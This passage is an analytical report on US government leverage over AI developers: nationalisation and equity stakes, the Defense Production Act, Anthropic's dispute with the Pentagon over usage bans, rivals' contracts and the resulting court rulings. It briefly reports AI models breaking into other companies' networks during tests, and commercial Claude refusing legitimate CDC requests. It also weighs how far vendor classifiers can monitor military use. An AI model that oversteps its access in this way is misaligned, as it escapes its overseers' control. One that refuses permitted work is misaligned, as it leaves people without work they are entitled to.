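Others have argued for going beyond half. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that no start-up could be trusted to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected the government to run a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, perhaps with the companies as nominally private contractors. His reasons were mainly about security. He argued that private labs could not keep foreign spies away from their models, and that decisions of that importance belonged in a military chain of command.

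Trump ruled out nationalising the labs in the same *TIME* interview. A president would in practice need Congress to pass a law, because the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. If 5% of Altman's six companies is worth $800 billion, all six would cost about $16 trillion, though taking over only the AI laboratories would cost much less. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, still thinks his peers are too relaxed and warns that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune (2026)).

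Nationalisation would also give one president direct command of the most capable models. Aschenbrenner would answer that an elected government is a safer owner than a few executives, but that depends on Congress and the courts being able to see what a secret project is doing. They are least likely to be able to do so in the emergency he had in mind.

### The owner as regulator

A government that owns shares in a company can lose money by regulating it strictly. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told NOTUS that this might make officials less willing to enforce safety rules. The sums could be large. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If the Commerce Department had owned shares in Anthropic in June 2026, as it did in Intel, its export restrictions would have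 threatened the value of those shares.

Supporters can reply that the government already gains from a booming AI industry through taxes, and that a separate body could hold the shares. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor through a ministry, while a different agency inspects its platforms for safety. Separation would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, since the same president would appoint people to both bodies. Sanders says his commissioners would use their votes to make the companies safer, and they might, but they would also manage the fund that pays voters their $1,000.

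Public stakes can also lead the government to favour some firms over others. The federal government now holds shares in 41 companies, by the Cato Institute's count. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes Cato's Tad DeHaven comparing the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". A government that owns part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic has a reason to send contracts to OpenAI. Altman's plan largely avoids this by taking the same percentage from each of six big companies, though the government would still have an interest in protecting those six from newcomers.

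David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes both versions. He called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned that public stakes could lead to nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Fortune adds that a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would amount to a bailout. The bailout objection is a good one against buying shares but a weak one against receiving them free, because the public could then lose only the shares it was given.

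### How the Defense Production Act works

A government that wants an AI model for defence doesn't have to own the developer. It can place a priority order under Title I of the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department's regulations set out the procedure:

1. An authorised agency, often the Pentagon, gives its order a rating, either DO or the more urgent DX, and a delivery date.
2. The company has two or three weeks to accept the order or give a permitted reason for rejecting it.
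3. The company must deliver on time even if this delays other customers. DX orders go first, then DO orders, then everyone else's. It also passes the rating on to its suppliers, who have to give the work the same priority.
4. The government pays, and the company can't charge it more than it charges for comparable orders. The act protects the company from damages claims by customers whose orders it had to delay.

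Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The fine would be negligible for a frontier firm, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

The act fits some demands on an AI developer well. If Anthropic were short of computing power, a rated order could put the Pentagon's requests ahead of a bank's. An order for the same model without the developer's use restrictions is a harder case. A company may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer would say its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that the exception is about matters like price and credit, and that otherwise any company could escape the act by adding a clause to its standard contract.

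An order to retrain the model would require the broadest reading of the act. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that a Claude without its trained refusals is a product it has never sold. Officials would point to the statute, which covers anyone the president finds "capable" of doing the work. They also have a partial precedent from April 2020, when the Trump administration used the act to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, a carmaker that had never sold one. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a partner and did not fight the order, so no judge had to decide whether the government could have forced it.

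A developer could also argue under the First Amendment that training a model to refuse certain requests expresses the developer's own views, and that the government can't compel it to express others. No court has decided whether the act can require a company to alter a model.

Even if the Pentagon won in court, it might not get a good model. The act doesn't cover employment contracts, so engineers who objected could resign. Those who stayed could do the work badly in ways testers might miss. The act also no longer lets officials seize property, so they couldn't take the weights and have someone else retrain the model.

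## Who sets the limits on military use: the Anthropic dispute and its rivals' contracts

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, then dropped the threat and excluded the company instead, so the dispute did not settle whether the Act can force a developer to change its model. The two sides disagreed on a fairly narrow question, whether the Pentagon should have to accept a vendor's limits on lawful uses to get its general-purpose model. Nobody disputes that a developer may forbid unlawful uses. Both sides also accepted that the Pentagon could switch to another vendor, and Amodei offered to help with the move.

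### From classified networks to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. From March 2025 Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its ordinary one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those bans were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Until February 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios'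 *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove all its use restrictions and accept an all-lawful-uses term. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language. By mid-February a senior official was complaining that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic wasn't practical, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026).

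In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the surveillance exception on public policy grounds and the weapons exception mostly on the product's limits. He argued that surveillance law is out of date because the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he objected only to fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He thought even these might prove critical to national defence one day, but said that today's models are too unreliable to run them.

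Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

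Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a valuable product can have an untrustworthy maker. But an official who feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to order the company to rework the model.

The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* summarises press reports on the last day of negotiations. On Friday morning, Hegseth's team was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate" that had softened the Pentagon's commitments in earlier drafts. By the afternoon, the two sides were deadlocked over bulk data about Americans. Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including location and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use its technology on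 classified material under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it wanted a binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off-limits, and the Pentagon refused.

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline had passed, Trump posted his order to stop using Anthropic's technology. He had reportedly told Hegseth that morning that the post was already written. The order gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company.

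The talks continued anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that the Pentagon would have been wrong to rely on a single model even without the dispute.

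### What each side said the other wanted

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, described "a simple, commonsense request" to use Claude for all lawful purposes. He said it would stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations. OpenAI, which was negotiating its own deal, got the impression that Pentagon officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. On this account, Anthropic gave up its place in the military to prevent uses the Pentagon did not intend.

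In his memo justifying the designation, Michael made the more serious charge that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December, where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. That would be alarming, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a software company to answer the phone. But Lin found no evidence, according to the order, that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Offering exceptions loosens a ban, although the vendor still decides who gets one.

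Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the rupture that the company did not object to that use, and the government doesn't dispute this. In his public statement, he said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations and that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

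The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile on weapons. Nobody seems to have named an operation that the weapons ban prevented, so the sides were arguing mainly about a principle and the future. The accounts are harder to reconcile on surveillance. If the reports about the final day are right, Michael wanted to do something specific with Americans' data that he regarded as lawful analysis and Anthropic regarded as mass surveillance.

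### What the other firms accepted

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" by 23 February. OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 27 February, the day of the rupture, and amended it three days later. It published the main clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), where it argued that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

Google amended its contract on 27 April. The company may not "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

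On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, with Oracle joining a few hours later. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complains that the Pentagon has told Congress almost nothing about these contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026).

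| Firm | Permission | Known limits | What the limits rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the rupture | National security work under a special usage policy | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Contract wording |
| OpenAI, 27 February, amended 2 March | All lawful purposes | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human; no deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data; no use by the NSA or other Pentagon intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Existing law and policy for weapons; contract wording for surveillance; technical controls that OpenAI keeps |
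| Google, 27 April | Any lawful government purpose | Language opposing domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Existing law; critics say the language doesn't bind the Pentagon, and Google adjusts its technical controls on request |
| xAI, February | All lawful use | None published | Existing law, as far as anyone outside can tell |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, by 1 May | Lawful operational use | None published | Existing law, as far as anyone outside can tell |

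A company that accepts the all-lawful-uses term can still decline to build particular systems. Tom's Hardware reported that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. OpenAI took a limited part in a contest for drone software, offering to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to control drones or select targets, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Declining lets a firm avoid work it objects to but does less to restrain the military, because the Pentagon can ask another contractor to build the weapon.

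The published extracts may leave out important terms. The news site The Intercept sued the Pentagon and obtained contract papers that include a version of OpenAI's earlier agreement calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company rejected this language and the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but officials blacked out all of its text. If OpenAI's account is right, a vendor could refuse a Pentagon term in early 2026 and keep its contract.

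### Whether limits tied to existing law add anything

OpenAI's weapons clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it adds very little to the rules that already bound the military. Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

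OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so officials couldn't widen their permission by rewriting them. The essay *All Lawful Use* objects that contracts don't usually work this way. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It cites the directive by date, January 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A government lawyer could easily read that as whatever policy is currently in force, and in a June memorandum Trump told Hegseth to update the directive.

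Surveillance law leaves a larger gap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy huge amounts of data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which could in effect become mass surveillance. The first version of OpenAI's contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with laws that allow such purchases. The amendment of 2 March prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information.

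That limits something the law allows, in a contract that otherwise permits all lawful purposes. But the limit depends on intent. An analyst looking for foreign agents might run purchased phone location data through the model and learn a great deal about thousands of Americans. The Pentagon could say that this was not deliberate surveillance of them.

The amendment also weakens the Pentagon's explanation of its break with Anthropic. Three days after reportedly refusing Anthropic a guarantee about commercial data, the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's ban on using such data to monitor Americans. Anthropic seems to have asked for more, since it wanted the data itself off-limits, and OpenAI's wording does not rule out other kinds of analysis. Even so, the Pentagon will evidently accept a vendor's limit on a lawful use, at least when the vendor has accepted the general principle first.

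Even a clause that merely repeats the law has some value. It allows the company to end the contract if it finds out that officials have broken the law, whereas the targets of a secret programme may never learn enough to sue.

### Whether a vendor can see what the military does

Anthropic could not monitor whether the Pentagon was following its two bans, so it relied on officials to keep their word. In its order, the court accepted that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

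Hegseth's allies had warned that a vendor might cut off its model during an operation, but that fear had little technical basis for Claude. Anthropic also couldn't have caught an official determined to ignore the bans. The bans might still have restrained less determined officials, because government lawyers read contracts and an employee might report a breach.

A developer can also train its model to refuse prohibited requests, which requires no monitoring, but the model can misjudge which requests to refuse. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude turned down some legitimate requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A military model might similarly refuse to help plan a lawful strike, or it might assist with surveillance because the request looked like market research.

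OpenAI describes much stronger controls. Its models run only in the cloud, behind classifiers (programs that check how people use the model) that OpenAI runs and updates itself. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. OpenAI believes it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If that is true, OpenAI has far more practical control over military use than Anthropic ever had. That makes it odd that the Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the same day it broke with Anthropic over whether a vendor could veto military uses.

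The classifiers probably can't do everything OpenAI hopes. If an analyst asks which phones visited two addresses in the same week, a classifier can't determine from the request whether the phones belong to Americans or how the Pentagon got the data. It also can't determine whether a person will seriously review a list of targets after the model produces it. OpenAI adds that fully autonomous weapons need a model running on the weapon itself, which its contract doesn't cover. But a drone with a working data link could take instructions from a model in a data centre, so restricting the model to the cloud makes full autonomy harder without ruling it out.

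These controls may not last, either. A classifier that OpenAI can tighten at its own discretion seems to be the kind of vendor control that Trump wanted to rule out in his June memorandum. The public doesn't know whether the Pentagon has asked OpenAI to give it up.

### Whether current models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A company has little commercial reason to admit that its product is inadequate, which makes the statement more credible. It could still be a polite cover for a moral objection. But Anthropic also offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, and by Amodei's account the Pentagon did not accept.

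Pentagon officials have said little to contradict Anthropic. Michael wrote in his memo that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but an enemy would try to manipulate any company's model, so it is also a reason not to let any model choose targets alone. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

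Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during tests. They show that a model can go well beyond what its developers intended, which would be disastrous in a weapon, but they don't measure how often a model would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. Measuring that would require giving a model and a trained crew the same sensor data, with jamming and decoys, and comparing their errors. Neither side has published such a test. Until someone does, the case for keeping a human in charge is stronger, because nobody can reverse a mistaken strike.

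But Khlaaf doesn't want the companies to make this judgement. She thinks independent assessors should examine the risks, and she told The Intercept that the state is ultimately responsible for decisions about targeting and guardrails in war. On that point she is closer to Hegseth than to Amodei, though she wants far more scrutiny of the military than Hegseth does.

Human control may also be a formality. Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" because an operator with no time to think merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice. Without a minimum time to think, a contract that requires human control could allow a weapon whose operator approves every target reflexively.

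### What would settle the dispute

The Pentagon could release the contracts. In her 6 July letter, Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. If it had, Hegseth would find it very hard to argue that he broke with Anthropic over a principle. The Intercept's lawsuit has produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the original four contracts and their amendments. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in September the site was still waiting for the classified agreements of OpenAI's rivals.

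Congress could do more by passing a law that requires a human decision before a weapon fires, or a warrant before an agency buys Americans' location data. The all-lawful-uses term would then include those limits for every vendor. Elected legislators would have set them, which would meet Hegseth's objection to unelected executives doing so. Legislation would also suit Amodei, who defends his surveillance ban by saying that the law hasn't caught up. Until Congress acts, his ban is easier to justify as a stopgap than as a permanent power for AI companies.

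The remaining disagreement is about what happens in practice, which an auditor with a security clearance could examine. The auditor would record how often models refused lawful requests during operations, the consequences of each refusal, and how often staff tried to do something the two bans covered. Claude Gov's risk scores would be a good place to start, if the Pentagon has kept them. A refusal that delayed a rescue would badly damage Anthropic's claim that its exceptions did no harm. If the auditor found no such case in almost two years of use, the Pentagon would have much less reason to insist on a model without limits. So far, the main public evidence on this point is Anthropic's sworn, unrebutted statement that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

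## Whether courts restrain an executive that singles out a firm

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes that Congress requires to be challenged in different courts, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026. It won in California in August and lost in Washington, D.C., in September. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own work, but most of what Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February has no legal force.

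### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had exposed military networks to counterfeit parts and malicious code. Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies. The table draws on the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

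| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or "otherwise" subverting it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise" manipulating it |
| Notice owed | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the milder measures considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first; in an urgent case, as soon as practicable afterwards |
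| How far the exclusion reaches | The Pentagon's national security systems, and technology bought for them | The agency's own contracts, and subcontracts for its work |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice |

Under either statute, the official must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither statute lets the defence secretary bar military suppliers from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth did in his post of 27 February.

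### The California case

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. It suspended Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by ordinary means. The government appealed in April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the other case. On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

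**Retaliation for speech.** The government may drop a supplier for many reasons, but not to punish it for what it says in public. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that the case involved only a contract dispute, not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had argued publicly about how far the government should use frontier AI, a question that matters to far more people than the parties to a contract.

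Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael wrote the four-page memo that supplied the entire rationale for the designation. In it, he said the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions could hardly explain the sudden alarm, because the Pentagon had accepted them for two years.

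Lin also relied on timing, but this part of her reasoning is weaker. She stressed that the measures came the day after Amodei's public statement of 26 February, but Hegseth had already threatened the designation on 24 February and tied the threat to the contract term. The press had covered the quarrel before the threat, so publicity may have provoked him, but the dates fit a contract dispute about as well.

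The breadth of the measures is better evidence. A customer who can't agree on terms stops buying, but Trump also told agencies with no national security role to drop Anthropic, and Hegseth tried to cut it off from every company that supplied the military. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

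The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. An earlier exchange might have changed the outcome, because the company could have corrected Michael's assumption that it could disable Claude during an operation. The government later stopped defending that claim in both courts.

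**The Administrative Procedure Act.** The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his ban on commercial dealings. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, because the statute covers covert acts by an adversary and Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His letters to six congressional committees did not discuss milder measures. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

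Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Lin also cited his email of 4 March about being "very close" to a deal. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the email, in which Michael asked to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" as one more change. It is hard to believe that he considered Anthropic a likely saboteur and also thought this change would resolve the dispute. By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

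Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. It mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing and did not show that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies which products to stop using. The loss made little practical difference, because Lin had already found that carrying out the order violated Anthropic's rights. But the ruling leaves room for a future president to order every agency to drop a firm, if nobody can show a retaliatory motive. Lin also rejected one of the claims against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because they had taken only provisional steps.

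Lin struck down Hegseth's two measures and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She refused to delay the injunction even for a week, noting that the government had been under the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. The court refused on 8 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict. The quotation is from the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's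 'supply chain risk' designation*. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly.

At the argument on 19 May, Katsas and Rao worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability alone can't justify excluding one company, because nobody can fully predict other developers' models either. Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. On 25 September, Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation, and Henderson dissented.

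**Bad motive was not required.** The case depended on the words "otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713. Anthropic argued that the earlier words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit their meaning, so that the section covers only hostile acts. Katsas gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, to arrange, operate or control. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the company acts with "noble intentions", though in his view those intentions made no difference.

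The wording gives Katsas some support. Congress had Section 3252 as a model when it wrote Section 4713, and it chose "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". The danger to a commander whose software will not work is also the same whatever the developer's motive.

But his definition covers nearly everything a software company does, since designing a product means controlling how it functions. Every major AI developer, for example, trains its models to refuse some requests. The remaining limits are the required findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would suffice, and the majority reviewed those leniently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national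 security was at stake. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

Katsas accepted three things as adequate evidence: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

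This evidence looks weaker when compared with the California record. In that record, the refusals came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. None of this shows that Claude Gov ever failed in military use.

The majority did not need such proof, because it was reviewing a prediction. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. A new version could contain a hidden restriction, since testers can't try every situation. But the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to deploy it, which makes the risk much smaller than the one Michael first described.

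**The constitutional claims.** The majority held that Anthropic received due process because the Pentagon promptly told it of the exclusion and the reasons, and then let it respond. Hegseth had used the exception for urgent cases to act before hearing from the company. Anthropic objected, but according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority treated any procedural failings as harmless because an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's mind. This reasoning is worrying because it would excuse officials from hearing a company first if they were already determined to ignore it.

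On free speech, Katsas accepted that Anthropic had spoken on a protected subject and that the Pentagon had acted against the company. He found no link between the two, because Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential.

Henderson dissented. She thought Section 4713, like Section 3252, requires malicious intent, so Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under either statute. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She believed Congress meant the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

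### The supporting briefs

Fifteen groups filed amicus briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one person filed for the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, free-speech groups, employees of OpenAI and Google, and several trade associations. Their number has no legal weight, but some of them gave the judges information that Anthropic could not easily supply on its own.

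The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) seeks to show why Anthropic's advocacy for limits on AI matters to the public, a point that supports treating that advocacy as protected speech. In California, trade associations described terminated contracts and said their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". AI workers told Lin that the measures would discourage debate among the people best placed to recognise misuse. Lin used both briefs as evidence that the government's conduct would deter an ordinary speaker.

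The government's one supporter was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed with Lin that an appeal to national security can't end judicial review, and accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying from such a vendor, but it doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to stop too.

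### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different statutes. Lin could not strike down the Section 4713 designation because Congress has barred every court except the D.C. Circuit from reviewing such designations. The D.C. Circuit was not hearing an appeal of Lin's ruling. It did not dispute her reading of "adversary" in Section 3252, and it found no adversary requirement in Section 4713.

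The rulings conflict more seriously on motive. Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, during the same quarrel, yet Lin found that he was punishing speech and Katsas found that he was responding to a refused contract term. Both can be partly right, because the refusal explains fairly well why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, while the wish to make an example of Anthropic explains much better why officials went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. But Lin applied her finding to the Section 3252 designation as well as to the broader measures, so some conflict remains.

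They also differ on due process. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before hearing from Anthropic, partly because the Pentagon controls when it deploys a new model. She relied on an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese company, before labelling it a Chinese military company. Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the September ruling conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents on due process.

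### What a defence contractor may do with Claude

Suppose a company writes software for an army command network, runs the payroll system at a military base, analyses satellite images for NASA and builds websites for shops. Its programmers want to use Claude for all four jobs. The table shows how each of Hegseth's measures would affect the company.

| Job | Post of 27 February | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
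|---|---|---|---|
| Army command network | Barred | Barred, unless Claude's part is only incidental | Barred |
| Base payroll | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| NASA images | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shop websites | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Legal force after the two rulings | None | None | In force |

If Lin's ruling were the only one, the company could use Claude for all four jobs unless the Pentagon had put an ordinary restriction in its contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the company must keep Claude out of the two Pentagon jobs but may still use it for NASA and the shops. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the Pentagon's instruction as a ban on using Anthropic's products in work for the department.

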